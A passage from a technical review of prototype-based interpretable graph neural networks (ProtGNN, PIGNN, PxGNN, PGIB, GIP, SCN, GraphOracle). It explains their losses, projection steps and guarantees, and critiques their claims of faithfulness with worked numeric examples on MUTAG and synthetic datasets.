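A prototype model uses the same few cases for every prediction, so a reader can get to know them, whereas a nearest-neighbour model shows different cases each time. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) brought the prototype approach from images to graphs in *ProtGNN*. Their model has five prototypes per class, so a two-class prediction rests on ten comparisons, while each of SE-GNN's votes involves at least 25 neighbours. They tested ProtGNN on molecules, BA-Shapes, and sentences converted to graphs with one node per word. Its accuracy was mostly close to that of ordinary GNNs.

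### From similarities to a prediction

ProtGNN can use any GNN as its encoder. It pools the node embeddings into one graph embedding *h* by summing them or taking the largest value in each coordinate. To classify a single node, ProtGNN uses only the part of the graph close enough to affect that node's embedding.

The prototype layer then compares *h* with each prototype $p_k$ using ProtoPNet's similarity function, $\mathrm{sim}(p_k,h)=\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$, where *d* is the distance between the two vectors. With ε at 0.0001, the highest possible score is 9.21, for an exact match. The score rises steeply only at close range. Reducing the squared distance from 4 to 1 adds 0.47, while reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 2.2. One very close prototype can therefore outweigh several moderately close ones.

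ProtGNN compares each prototype only once, with the embedding of the whole graph, whereas ProtoPNet keeps the score of the best-matching patch. A high ProtGNN score therefore doesn't indicate which part of a molecule resembles the prototype.

As in ProtoPNet, the final layer computes a weighted sum of the similarities for each class. At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for every other class. Suppose there are two prototypes for mutagenic molecules, M1 and M2, and two for harmless ones, H1 and H2:

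| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity | Added to "mutagenic" | Added to "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.1 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0 |
| M2 | 4 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| H1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| H2 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Total | | | 2.62 | 1.39 |

The totals differ by 1.23, which softmax converts to a 77% probability of "mutagenic". M1 supplies over 90% of the winning total, so "the molecule resembles M1" is a fair summary of this prediction.

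Chen and colleagues gave each ProtoPNet prototype a starting weight of −0.5 for every class other than its own. With these weights in the two-class example, resembling a harmless case would also count directly against "mutagenic". The difference between the two class scores would be 1.5 times as large, and the probability would be 86%. Chen and colleagues kept these weights fixed while the rest of the network trained, then adjusted the last layer separately with a penalty that pushed the −0.5 weights towards zero. They wanted to limit arguments such as "this bird belongs to one species because it doesn't look like another".

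Zhang and colleagues describe no such stage. In ProtGNN, the weights of 1 and 0 are only starting values, and gradient descent can change them along with the model's other parameters. A trained model could give a mutagenic prototype some weight for "harmless", or a negative weight for its own class. Readers therefore need the weights as well as the similarities to check a prediction.

### Three losses that arrange the prototypes

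A network trained only to classify correctly could put its prototypes in places that mean nothing to a reader. ProtGNN's training objective therefore adds three terms to cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability:

$$\text{cross-entropy}+0.10\,\mathrm{Clst}+0.05\,\mathrm{Sep}+0.01\,\mathrm{Div}$$

The cluster cost, Clst, is the squared distance from each training graph to the nearest prototype of its own class, averaged over all *n* training graphs:

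$$\mathrm{Clst}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p\,\in\,\text{own class}}\lVert f(x_i)-p\rVert^2$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the embedding of training graph $x_i$. Without this cost, every prototype could end up far from every graph. The model might still classify well, because only the differences between the class totals matter and larger weights could magnify small differences. But no real subgraph would resemble the prototypes, so a drawing of the subgraph closest to a prototype would be misleading.

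The separation cost, Sep, rewards distance from the nearest prototype of any other class:

$$\mathrm{Sep}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p\,\in\,\text{other classes}}\lVert f(x_i)-p\rVert^2$$

The separation cost discourages prototypes from settling on something that both classes share. In the example above, the nearest harmless prototype is at a squared distance of 1. If training moved both harmless prototypes to a squared distance of 4, this graph's contribution to the objective would fall by 0.15. The separation cost has no lower limit, so it keeps falling as the distance grows, even after the similarity scores have become negligible.

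Both costs come from ProtoPNet. Zhang and colleagues added the diversity loss, Div, because they found that some learned prototypes were very close to each other. Five near-copies would give a reader one case instead of five. The loss penalises every pair of prototypes in the same class whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.3:

$$\mathrm{Div}=\sum_{\text{classes}}\ \sum_{i\ne j}\max\big(0,\ \cos(p_i,p_j)-0.3\big)$$

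A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so the loss favours widely spread prototypes, though its weight is small. The loss depends on the angles between prototypes, while the prediction depends on distances. The prototypes (1, 0) and (3, 0) get a large penalty because they point the same way, although their squared distance is 4. But (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are at right angles and get no penalty, even though their squared distance is only 0.02 and most graphs would score almost the same against both.

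### Turning a prototype into a drawing

ProtGNN adapts ProtoPNet's projection step to graphs, with subgraphs in place of image patches:

$$p_j\leftarrow\arg\min_{\tilde h}\lVert\tilde h-p_j\rVert,\qquad \tilde h=f(\text{subgraph of a training graph in the class of }p_j)$$

ProtGNN can then display the closest subgraph as the prototype. The encoder processes that subgraph on its own, so nothing outside it contributes to the prototype's vector. In ProtoPNet, parts of the image outside a patch may contribute. ProtGNN's matching rule treats each prototype separately, so two prototypes can be assigned the same subgraph despite the diversity loss.

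Comparing a prototype with a new input is less straightforward, because the prototype is a small subgraph and the input is a whole graph. For example, a molecule might have 26 atoms, each with the embedding (0.1, 0), and a prototype might consist of five such atoms. If the encoder adds up the node embeddings, the molecule becomes (2.6, 0) and the prototype becomes (0.5, 0). Their similarity is only 0.20, although all the atoms are of the same kind. If the encoder instead takes the largest value in each coordinate, both vectors are (0.1, 0) and match exactly. A low score can therefore mean that the molecule is larger than the prototype, even if it contains the pattern drawn for the prototype.

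ProtoPNet can find the closest patch by checking every patch in an image, but a graph has far more parts to check. The molecules in MUTAG have 26 atoms on average, according to *Literature Review* (2022), a survey of methods for comparing molecular graphs, and there are about 67 million ways to choose a subset of 26 atoms. A computer could check every connected subgraph of five or fewer atoms, because 26 atoms form fewer than 84,000 sets of that size and most of those aren't connected. But an exhaustive search becomes impractical for larger patterns or for graphs with hundreds of nodes.

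Training lasts up to 500 epochs (passes through the training data) and ends early if accuracy on held-out graphs stops improving. Zhang and colleagues project the prototypes every 50 epochs after epoch 100, starting at epoch 150. Between projections, gradient descent continues to change both the prototypes and the encoder, so a drawing of a prototype can go out of date.

### Searching by pruning

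Zhang and colleagues find the subgraphs with Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to decide which moves to examine further. Yuan, Yu and colleagues had already used it in SubgraphX, a post-hoc explainer that searches for the subgraph most responsible for a prediction (*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, 2021).

The search begins with a complete training graph and removes one node at a time, keeping the remaining subgraph connected. From each subgraph, ProtGNN considers removing up to ten nodes, choosing those on the periphery with the fewest connections. In a molecule, these include hydrogens and the oxygens of a nitro group, which have one bond each. Pruning stops when five or fewer nodes remain.

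For every action, the search calculates an immediate reward *R*, the similarity between the prototype and the subgraph that remains after pruning. It also records *C*, the number of times it has chosen the action, and *Q*, the average similarity of the final subgraphs it reached afterwards. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

$$Q+\lambda R\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum C}}{1+C}$$

where the sum covers all the actions available in that state and λ is 5. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried.

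Suppose the search has pruned atom A three times, with an average result of 2.0 and an immediate reward of 1.8. It has pruned atom B once, with an average result of 1.2 and an immediate reward of 1.5. The formula gives A a value of 6.5 and B a value of 8.7, so the search tries B again despite its lower average. If it had tried each atom ten times with the same averages, the values would be 5.7 for A and 4.2 for B, so the search would choose A.

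When the search reaches a final subgraph, it updates *C* and *Q* for every action along the path and starts again from the complete graph. It does this 20 times. Reducing a 26-atom molecule to five atoms takes 21 steps with up to ten choices at each, so 20 attempts cover a tiny fraction of the possible paths. Most of the attempts also go towards exploring, since visiting each of two atoms ten times would use up all 20.

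ProtGNN selects the best match from all the subgraphs it has expanded, including those from the middle of a path, whereas Yuan and colleagues select only from the final ones. The difference is visible in the drawings. A benzene ring has six atoms, so with a stopping size of five, a prototype that shows a complete ring can't be a final subgraph.

Projection replaces the prototype with the embedding of whichever subgraph the search selects. Immediately after projection, the drawn subgraph therefore corresponds exactly to the prototype, even if the search missed a closer subgraph. Such a miss moves the prototype farther than necessary, which may reduce accuracy.

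In SubgraphX, Yuan and colleagues use a different reward, the Shapley value, which here is the average change in the prediction from adding a subgraph to various selections of other nodes. They considered giving each subgraph to the network on its own but decided that this would miss its interactions with the rest of the graph. ProtGNN does encode each subgraph on its own. This suits projection, which needs a subgraph whose own embedding can serve as the prototype, but it doesn't show that the subgraph influenced how the network classified the molecule it came from.

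The searches also take time, because the projection formula requires one for every pairing of a prototype with a training graph of its class. About 150 of MUTAG's 188 molecules are used for training, so each projection needs about 750 searches. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of ProtGNN's extra training time to this step.

### Highlighting part of the input

ProtGNN+ extends ProtGNN to also show which part of the input graph resembles each prototype. It prunes the input separately for each prototype and calculates the similarity from the remaining subgraph. With ten prototypes, one molecule can produce ten different subgraphs, each contributing one score to the prediction.

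A tree search could find these subgraphs too, but it would have to run again for every new graph, and training with it on BBBP took over two hours. Zhang and colleagues instead train a small neural network to weight the edges, much as PGExplainer does. For the edge between nodes *i* and *j*, it takes the two nodes' embeddings and the prototype and returns a weight between 0 and 1:

$$e_{ij}=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\mathrm{MLP}([z_i;\,z_j;\,p_k])\big)$$

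Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the node embeddings, and the semicolons join the three vectors end to end. Because the prototype is one of the inputs, the same bond can have a high weight for one prototype and a low weight for another. The number of calculations is proportional to the number of edges. This network starts training after epoch 200, when the encoder and prototypes have begun to settle, and its training then alternates with theirs. ProtGNN+ still uses the tree search for projection.

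The training objective rewards similarity to the prototype and penalises subgraphs that exceed a size budget *B*:

$$\max_\theta\ \ \mathrm{sim}\big(p_k,f(G_s)\big)-\lambda_b\,\max\Big(0,\ \sum e_{ij}-B\Big)$$

The parameters of the small network are θ, and $G_s$ is the input graph with its weighted edges. Zhang and colleagues set *B* to 10 and $\lambda_b$ to 0.01.

The budget limits only the total weight, so the network can meet it without singling out particular bonds. A molecule with 28 bonds stays within the budget if every bond has a weight of 0.35. If all 28 bonds keep their full weight, the penalty is only 0.18, or 0.46 if the sum counts each bond in both directions. Reducing the squared distance from 1 to 0.1 raises the similarity score by 1.7. The network could therefore keep the whole molecule whenever that noticeably improved the match. A drawing that shows only the highest-weighted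 bonds would then leave out others that contributed to the score.

This training also maximizes the similarity to every prototype, including those of the wrong class. In the earlier example, suppose pruning reduces the squared distance to H1 from 1 to 0.1 and leaves the other three similarities unchanged. The total for "harmless" then rises from 1.39 to 3.09 and exceeds the 2.62 for "mutagenic". ProtGNN+ can therefore misclassify a molecule that ProtGNN would classify correctly.

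### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Zhang and colleagues address this risk with Theorem 1, which gives conditions under which pruning can't spoil a correct prediction. The two versions must share an encoder, every class must have the same number of prototypes *m*, and the weights in the last layer must be exactly 1 and 0. The remaining conditions depend on a number δ between 0 and 1:

- Every prototype of the correct class must lie within $\sqrt{1-\delta}$ of the whole graph's embedding.
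- For those prototypes, pruning may move the embedding by at most $\sqrt{1+\delta}-1$ times its distance to the prototype.
- For prototypes of other classes, it may move the embedding by at most θ times the distance, minus $\sqrt\varepsilon$, where θ is now the smaller of $\sqrt{1+\delta}-1$ and $1-1/\sqrt{2-\delta}$.
- Before pruning, the correct class's total must exceed the next highest by at least $2m\log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$.

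These conditions are demanding, as some values for *m* = 5 show. Each permitted movement is a percentage of the distance to the prototype, before subtracting the 0.01 that $\sqrt\varepsilon$ contributes for other classes.

| δ | Greatest distance to correct-class prototypes | Permitted movement, correct class | Permitted movement, other classes | Required margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 7.4 |
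| 0.44 | 0.75 | 20% | 20% | 8.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 38% | 4.7% | 7.4 |

The required margin is always above about 6.9, because (1+δ)(2−δ) is always greater than 2. In a two-class problem, a margin of 6.9 means a probability of 99.9%. A graph can fall just short of this minimum even when all five correct-class prototypes are at a squared distance of 0.25 and the five others are at 4. The requirement comes near the minimum only when δ is close to 0 or 1, and pruning is then allowed to move the embedding only very slightly.

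The condition on distance also conflicts with how ProtGNN learns. The cluster cost pulls each graph's embedding towards one prototype and the diversity loss encourages the others to point in different directions, but the theorem requires all five to be close to the same graph. For other classes, the theorem allows pruning to move the embedding at most about a fifth of the way to any prototype, although the edge-weighting network is trained to close that gap completely. In the example where the prediction changed, the distance to H1 fell from 1 to 0.32, so the embedding moved at least 68% of its original distance from H1.

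The weights are another obstacle because the theorem concerns the trained model, and gradient descent may have changed them from their initial values of 1 and 0.

Chen and colleagues had proved a nearly identical theorem about a different step, the projection that moves ProtoPNet's prototypes. It gives the conditions under which the model's predictions do not change when the prototypes move. The similarity score depends only on the distance between a prototype and an embedding, so the same calculation works whichever of them moves. ProtoPNet's ten prototypes per class raise the minimum margin to 13.9.

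Zhang and colleagues regard the similar accuracy of ProtGNN and ProtGNN+ as empirical verification of Theorem 1. But two models can have the same accuracy while making different mistakes, and the paper doesn't report how many test graphs meet the theorem's conditions. The results show that pruning did little harm to overall accuracy on these datasets, which could be true even if the theorem applied to none of the graphs.

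The theorem also concerns accuracy rather than faithfulness. At most it shows a limited form of sufficiency, because the prediction stays correct when ProtGNN+ works from the pruned graphs. Two very different subgraphs could both satisfy the theorem if their embeddings were suitable. It also doesn't show that altering the highlighted part would change the prediction.

### The MUTAG case study and the claim of faithfulness

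The main evidence for the explanations is a worked example from MUTAG. Zhang and colleagues show how ProtGNN+ decides whether a molecule is mutagenic by displaying the prototypes with the largest weights for each class next to the matching parts of the molecule. They report that the mutagenic prototypes capture nitro groups and carbon rings. In one comparison, the highlighted part of the molecule contains a nitro group and part of a ring, much like the prototype.

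This evidence is qualitative, and the drawings match chemical knowledge well. But *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey of explanation methods, cautions that such visual judgements can't be fully trusted without a known correct answer. This dataset's composition adds to the doubt.

The molecules come from *Structure-activity relationship of mutagenic aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds*, a 1991 study by Debnath, Lopez de Compadre and colleagues. As the title suggests, all 188 molecules contain rings and nitro groups. *Literature Review* gives the split as 125 with high mutagenic activity and 63 with little or none. The presence of a ring and a nitro group therefore can't distinguish the two classes, even though it seems like a natural explanation. Debnath and colleagues found that activity depended mainly on how readily a molecule dissolves in oil rather than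 water and on the energy of one of its electron orbitals. Molecules with three or more fused rings were much more potent than those with one or two.

A prototype that shows a nitro group may still be useful to the model, because its embedding can reflect more than the group's presence, such as the number of groups. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) took a GNN trained on MUTAG and tested it on 6,000 graphs with different numbers of nitro groups. The results indicated that the network relied on how many there were, and it tended to predict "non-mutagenic" unless a graph contained enough nitro groups. That network wasn't ProtGNN, but ProtGNN could learn the same rule, especially if its encoder sums the node embeddings. A reader who saw a prototype with one nitro group would then probably conclude that the group's presence mattered, when the model was in effect counting groups. Comparing the prototype's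 scores for mutagenic and non-mutagenic nitro compounds would help to distinguish these two explanations.

Zhang and colleagues also compare ProtGNN+ with GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on one MUTAG molecule and one BA-Shapes node. They conclude that ProtGNN+ captures the nitro group and the house motif, while the other two methods fail to. The comparison covers only two examples and measures only plausibility.

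Another figure plots the BBBP graphs and prototypes in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar embeddings close together. The prototypes are near the centres of groups of graphs. This suggests that the cluster cost is working, but it doesn't show whether the drawings explain the predictions.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the worked example and the model's design that the explanation takes part in the computation and is "always faithful to the classification decisions". The phrase closely follows a sentence by Chen and colleagues, who were criticising prototypes extracted from a network after training. They wrote that explanations based on such prototypes are not always faithful, because the prototypes take no part in the computation. It doesn't follow that an explanation is always faithful when its prototypes do take part.

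The claim holds for the numbers, because anyone with the similarities and the last layer's weights can recompute the prediction exactly. It also holds for a prototype's drawing immediately after projection, when the vector and the subgraph correspond. Whether it holds for the highlighted part of the input depends on the version. ProtGNN+ uses its weighted subgraphs to predict, but partly present edges may contribute to the score without appearing in the drawing. The original ProtGNN predicts from the whole graph, so any subgraph highlighted in the input would be a post-hoc explanation and would risk misrepresenting the model, which Zhang and colleagues set out to avoid.

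## Other ways to build prototypes and make them visible

ProtGNN needs a slow tree search to draw its prototypes, and its similarity scores don't show where in the graph a match lies. Later designs change what the model compares with a prototype, how it draws the prototype, or both. Two recent models don't use learned prototypes.

### Comparing prototypes with single nodes

The nearest thing in a graph to one of ProtoPNet's image patches is a node. Ragno, La Rosa and Capobianco (2024), in *Prototype-Based Interpretable Graph Neural Networks*, compare every node's embedding $h_n$ with every prototype $p_j$ and keep the best match:

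$$g_j=\max_{n}\ \mathrm{sim}(h_n,p_j)$$

As in ProtoPNet, a final layer computes a weighted sum of these similarities for each class. The model, which later papers call PIGNN, classifies a single node using only that node's similarities.

This makes projection easy. The GNN computes an embedding for every node anyway, and a small dataset such as MUTAG contains only a few thousand atoms, so the model can compare a prototype with every atom in its class. This comparison always finds the closest atom, which a tree search can't guarantee. It also removes the mismatch between a small prototype and a large molecule, because both vectors now describe one node.

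Because PIGNN keeps only the best match, it discards the number of matches. A molecule with three widely separated nitro groups may score the same as a molecule with one. If activity depended on the number of groups, PIGNN could learn this only where the groups were close enough to affect the same node.

To draw a match, Ragno and colleagues highlight everything within *k* steps of the best-matching node, where *k* is the number of message-passing layers (three in their experiments). This region contains every node whose features could have affected the embedding, so paper D from the earlier example would appear in the picture. But it can also contain many nodes that made no difference. The drawing shades each node by its own similarity to the prototype, but the prediction uses only the highest of these similarities. A dark node next to the centre therefore did not necessarily raise the score.

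Ragno and colleagues built two versions. One keeps ProtoPNet's distance-based similarity and its training costs. The other copies TesNet, a later image classifier, which measures similarity as $h^{\top}p/\lVert h\rVert$ and adds two costs:

$$\mathrm{Orth}=\sum_k\lVert P_kP_k^{\top}-I\rVert_F^2,\qquad \mathrm{ClassSep}=-\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sum_{k_1<k_2}\lVert P_{k_1}^{\top}P_{k_1}-P_{k_2}^{\top}P_{k_2}\rVert_F$$

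The rows of $P_k$ are the prototypes of class *k*, *I* is the identity matrix, and the double bars with F mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Orth is zero only if every prototype has length 1 and is at right angles to the others in its class, so a low value rules out near-copies. Orth is 1.28 for the prototypes (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and 1.96 for (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the nearly identical pair that ProtGNN's diversity loss did not penalize.

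ClassSep compares the directions that different classes use. It equals −1 if one class has the prototype (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), and 0 if both have (1, 0), so minimising it pushes the classes apart. The paper's text describes the term as encouraging similarity between classes, but this contradicts the formula, and only the formula makes sense.

On Ba2Motif, the house-class prototypes of a ProtoPNet-style model all matched the house, but the prototypes for the other class matched a three-node loop instead of the planted five-node cycle. Over 86% of that class's graphs had a similarity above 0.95 to these loop prototypes. Ragno and colleagues suspect an artefact of how the dataset was generated. A plausibility test would mark the loop prototypes as wrong, though they may accurately reflect what the model learned. It is still unclear what the model learned, because a house also has a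 three-node loop under its roof, so the loop alone can't separate the classes. Ragno and colleagues don't report removing the loop to see whether the prediction changed.

Fidelity+, a more general test of necessity, measures how far performance falls when the highlighted part of the graph is masked. PIGNN's explanations mostly scored higher on it than those of GNNExplainer and DeepLIFT, a post-hoc method that uses gradients. GNNExplainer also took up to 20 times as long. However, a three-step neighbourhood can be a large share of a small graph, and masking a large share is likely to change any prediction, so the comparison is fair only if each method masks about the same amount.

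Using more prototypes didn't reliably help either. Ragno and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 15 per class, and on most datasets different prototypes ended up representing the same subgraphs.

### Generating a prototype graph

ProtGNN and PIGNN can only display pieces of training graphs, and these may not be typical of their class. Dai (2022), in *Towards Prototype-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network*, generates the prototypes instead. In this model, PxGNN, each prototype is a table of learnable embeddings, one for each node of a small graph. A generator turns the table into features and edges:

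$$\tilde x_i=\mathrm{MLP}(\tilde h_i),\qquad \tilde S_{ij}=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(W[\tilde x_i;\tilde x_j]\big)$$

The first formula gives node *i* its features, and the second gives every pair of nodes an edge weight between 0 and 1.

Without other guidance, the generator could produce graphs unlike any in the data, so Dai trains it to rebuild real graphs. A two-layer GCN encodes a real graph as node embeddings, and the generator reconstructs the original features and edges from them. The reconstruction loss is the squared error in the features plus a penalty for giving true edges a low weight or absent edges a high one. Because most pairs of nodes have no edge, the loss uses only 50 sampled absent edges for each true one.

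Training begins with the encoder, the generator and an ordinary softmax classifier. Dai then takes all the graphs that this classifier assigns to a class and groups their embeddings with K-means, which finds a chosen number of cluster centres, here between two and six. The real graph nearest each centre provides the starting embeddings for one prototype. The full objective for the rest of training is

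$$L_c+\alpha L_{rec}+\beta L_R$$

where $L_c$ pulls each labelled graph towards the prototypes of its class and away from the others, $L_{rec}$ is the reconstruction loss, and $L_R$ penalises prototypes for moving away from their starting embeddings.

The starting graph also affects which edges remain. An edge already in it stays if its new weight exceeds 0.2, while a new edge appears only if its weight exceeds 0.8. The final graph would therefore include an original edge with a weight of 0.35 but not a new one with a weight of 0.75.

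These thresholds matter because the edge formula can't produce some simple shapes by itself. Before the sigmoid, the formula adds one number for the first node to one number for the second. In a square with corners 1, 2, 3 and 4, the sides 1–4 and 2–3 use the same four numbers as the diagonals 1–3 and 2–4, so the two pairs have the same total. This means these two sides can't both exceed a threshold while both diagonals fall below it. A house contains such a square, so a house-shaped prototype must get much of its shape from its starting graph.

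PxGNN predicts with the same kind of vote as SE-GNN, but uses generated prototypes instead of labelled nodes. It encodes the test graph and every prototype graph, finds the nearest prototypes, and weights their labels by similarity. The number of prototypes used in the vote equals the number per class. With three per class, if the nearest three all represent mutagenic molecules, the predicted probability of "mutagenic" is 100%, however close the fourth is.

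Thresholds remove the prototype graph's weak edges before the encoder receives it, so the drawing shows the same edges that the model compares. PxGNN therefore doesn't need projection or a search. The surviving edges keep their weights, so edges of 0.35 and 0.95 look the same unless the drawing shows those weights. The node features are also generated numbers, so an "atom" may be partly carbon and partly nitrogen, which a drawing may not show. On Cora, Dai first compresses the word counts into a smaller set of combined features, so a prototype there is a group of imaginary papers whose features are not individual words. PxGNN also doesn't show which part of the test graph resembles the prototype.

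To test the learned prototypes against known answers, Dai built Syn-SST from a dataset of sentences converted to graphs. It has five true prototypes for each of two classes, and 20 altered copies of each prototype. A separately trained network embedded the true and learned prototypes, and Dai measured the distance between them. For comparison, two post-hoc explainers extracted the parts they scored as important from the most central graph of each class.

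| Method | Distance on BA-Shapes | Distance on Syn-SST |
|---|---|---|
| PxGNN | 0.105 | 2.231 |
| SubgraphX | 0.364 | 2.936 |
| PGExplainer | 0.606 | 2.884 |

PxGNN's prototypes were closest to the true ones on both datasets. But the true prototypes in Syn-SST are whole graphs, which disadvantages methods that cut graphs down. PxGNN also starts each prototype from a training graph, and every training graph in Syn-SST is an altered copy of a true prototype. Dai doesn't compare against the unmodified starting graphs in this test, though they would have been a more demanding baseline. On Pubmed and the full sentence dataset, prototypes fixed at their starting graphs did clearly worse, so the later training contributes something.

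A second test gave the prototypes to a separately trained GNN and recorded how confidently it assigned them to the right class. On MUTAG, confidence averaged 94.5% for PxGNN's prototypes and 55.9% for ProtGNN's. This measures how typical the prototypes look to another network, not how PxGNN itself used them.

### Compressing the input before the comparison

Seo, Kim and Park (2023), in *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck*, keep ProtGNN's tree search for drawing prototypes, but their model, PGIB, selects an important subgraph of the input and compares only that subgraph with the prototypes.

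The selection relies on mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. An information bottleneck looks for a subgraph *S* of the graph *G* that is informative about the label *Y* but retains little else:

$$\min_S\ -I(Y;S)+\beta I(G;S)$$

Seo and colleagues bring in the prototypes *P* by splitting the first term into two, and then split the second of these again:

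$$-I(Y;S)=-I(Y;S,P)+I(Y;P\mid S),\qquad I(Y;P\mid S)=I(P;Y,S)-I(S;P)$$

This leaves four terms to minimise:

| Term | Effect of minimising it | Treatment in PGIB |
|---|---|---|
| $-I(Y;S,P)$ | the subgraph and prototypes together predict the label | cross-entropy |
| $I(P;Y,S)$ | the prototypes lose information about the label and subgraph | left out, because it would make prototypes harder to interpret |
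| $-I(S;P)$ | subgraphs and prototypes become informative about each other | a linear layer that predicts the prototype from the subgraph, or a contrastive loss |
| $\beta I(G;S)$ | the subgraph retains less of the input | noise added to the node embeddings |

With the second term included, the objective gives no reason to prefer one set of prototypes to another. The split is exact, so the two parts of the first equation always add up to $-I(Y;S)$, whatever the prototypes are. Suppose the subgraph supplies 0.6 of the one bit needed to determine a two-class label, and adding the prototypes raises this to 0.8. The parts are then −0.8 and 0.2, which still add up to −0.6. The prototypes affect the objective only through the omission of the second term and the approximations, so the theory justifies compressing the input but not the choice of prototypes.

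PGIB selects the subgraph with a small network that gives each node a probability of being kept. If a node isn't kept, PGIB replaces its embedding with random noise that has the same average and spread as the node embeddings in that graph. Another loss encourages neighbouring nodes to be kept or dropped together. PGIB makes this replacement after message passing, so the embeddings of the kept nodes already contain information from the dropped ones. If PGIB kept papers A, B and C but dropped D, D would still influence the result.

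PGIB also weakens the guarantee that made prototypes attractive, because its last layer receives the subgraph's embedding as well as the similarity scores, so part of the prediction bypasses the prototypes. Suppose the similarities contribute 2.0 to "mutagenic" and 1.5 to "harmless", while the embedding contributes 0.2 and 1.1. The model predicts "harmless" by 2.6 to 2.2, although the similarities favour "mutagenic". When Seo and colleagues illustrate the model's reasoning, they add up only the contributions from the similarities.

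Tests by another team suggest that the bypass matters in practice. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, trained PGIB on HIN, a set of graphs that record face-to-face contacts in a hospital. It classified about 86% of the test graphs correctly, as did an ordinary GIN. They then masked the half of the prototypes whose weights differed most between classes. The probability of the correct class fell by only 0.4 percentage points on average. When they kept only those prototypes, it fell by 31.5 points. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the subgraph embedding that PGIB passes to its last layer. (Their PGIB results on Ba2Motif show much less, because the model reached only 54% accuracy there, close to guessing.)

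In their own tests, Seo and colleagues evaluated the subgraph using four properties of molecules from ZINC, a database of compounds for sale. They split each molecule into the half of its atoms that PGIB rated most important and the remaining half. Accuracy was 38 to 54 percentage points lower with only the important half than with the whole molecule, and 64 to 80 points lower with only the other half. PGIB therefore identified the more useful half, and it did at least as well as the four rival methods on every measure. But a fall of 38 points or more means the selected atoms were far from sufficient. VGIB, an earlier bottleneck model without prototypes, came within five points of PGIB throughout, so most of this performance probably comes from the noise-based selection.

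Those results include a useful step that merges duplicate prototypes. PGIB starts with seven prototypes per class and finds pairs that give similar scores to all the training subgraphs. It deletes one prototype from each pair and adds its weights to the other's. This step compares prototypes by the scores they give, whereas ProtGNN's diversity loss uses the angle between them. Merging improved all eight scores on ZINC.

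Seo and colleagues also show that PGIB highlights nitro groups in MUTAG, while ProtGNN tends to include rings. PGIB's explanations are more plausible, but they are weak evidence of what separated the classes, because all 188 molecules have a nitro group. PGIB was also more accurate on MUTAG, at 85.0% against ProtGNN's 80.5%.

### Dividing the graph into clusters

A single small subgraph can't show how distant parts of a graph relate. Global Interactive Pattern learning (GIP; Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by simplifying the whole graph. *Subgraph Concept Networks* (Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues, 2026) describes GIP as grouping the nodes into clusters, then matching the resulting coarse graph with a set of prototype graphs. A molecule with 26 atoms might become four nodes that stand for two rings, a chain and a nitro group, with edges where these parts meet.

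GIP clusters a graph's nodes into a coarser graph, so a prototype can show how parts are arranged, which a five-atom fragment can't. But the clustering introduces a new approximation, because each coarse node summarises many original nodes, and two clusters with similar summaries may contain different atoms. A poor grouping can also hide the pattern that matters. GIP needs an additional loss to stop all the nodes from falling into one cluster, and its designers still have to choose the number of prototypes per class.

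Magister and colleagues borrow the clustering but use no prototypes. Their Subgraph Concept Network (SCN) looks for concepts, which are patterns that recur across graphs and appear as groups of similar embeddings. It works in four steps:

1. A GNN computes node embeddings and gives each node a share in each of *K* clusters.
2. For each cluster, a separate set of layers processes the graph again, with the nodes weighted by their shares in that cluster.
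3. The model pools each cluster into one vector, and a small network converts the vector into an importance score between 0 and 1.
4. The final layers predict the class from the *K* scores.

A reader sees the original graph, coloured by cluster, with a score for each cluster. This method needs neither projection nor a fixed set of cases for each class, though someone must still choose *K*. The picture shows where a score came from, but the reader has no known case to compare it with that would explain why the score is high.

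To test whether the concepts contain enough information for the task, Magister and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict the labels from them. On Grid, where half the graphs contain a three-by-three grid, the cluster concepts alone gave 61.6% accuracy. Adding the importance scores raised this to 97.6%. On House-Colour, where the label depends on the colour of a planted house, the figures were 50.4% and 98.3%. Nearly all the useful information was therefore in the scores rather than in the concepts meant to explain them.

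The scores are also hard to interpret. In Grid-House, a graph is positive if it contains a grid or a house but not both. In one example with both, SCN put the two motifs in the same cluster and gave it a score of 0.76. The other three clusters covered the random base graph, which doesn't affect the label, yet they scored between 0.55 and 0.74. Magister and colleagues point out that the model doesn't tie high scores to importance, so a score near 0 could be equally informative.

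### Using real subgraphs throughout

GraphOracle, the model that Liu and colleagues propose in place of ProtGNN and PGIB, has no learned prototype vectors either. It collects real subgraphs before training by taking random walks of nine or ten steps from well-connected nodes, and keeps the nodes that each walk visits. In an example on MUTAG it used 100 such subgraphs. A GIN encodes the input graph *G* and every subgraph $S_j$ separately, and the model computes a similarity for each pair:

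$$\psi(G,S_j)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_G-z_{S_j}\rVert^2}{2\theta^2}\right)$$

Here $z_G$ and $z_{S_j}$ are the two embeddings, and θ is 1. Fully connected layers then predict the class from the list of similarities.

Each case is a real subgraph from the start, so training needs no tree search and the case's drawing can't go out of date, as a ProtGNN prototype's drawing can between projections. Liu and colleagues report that GraphOracle ran at least twice as fast as every other method they timed. However, the model can only use patterns that its random walks find. Because it adds up node embeddings, it also has ProtGNN's problem with size. The 26-atom molecule and five-atom fragment from the earlier example would have a similarity of only 0.11.

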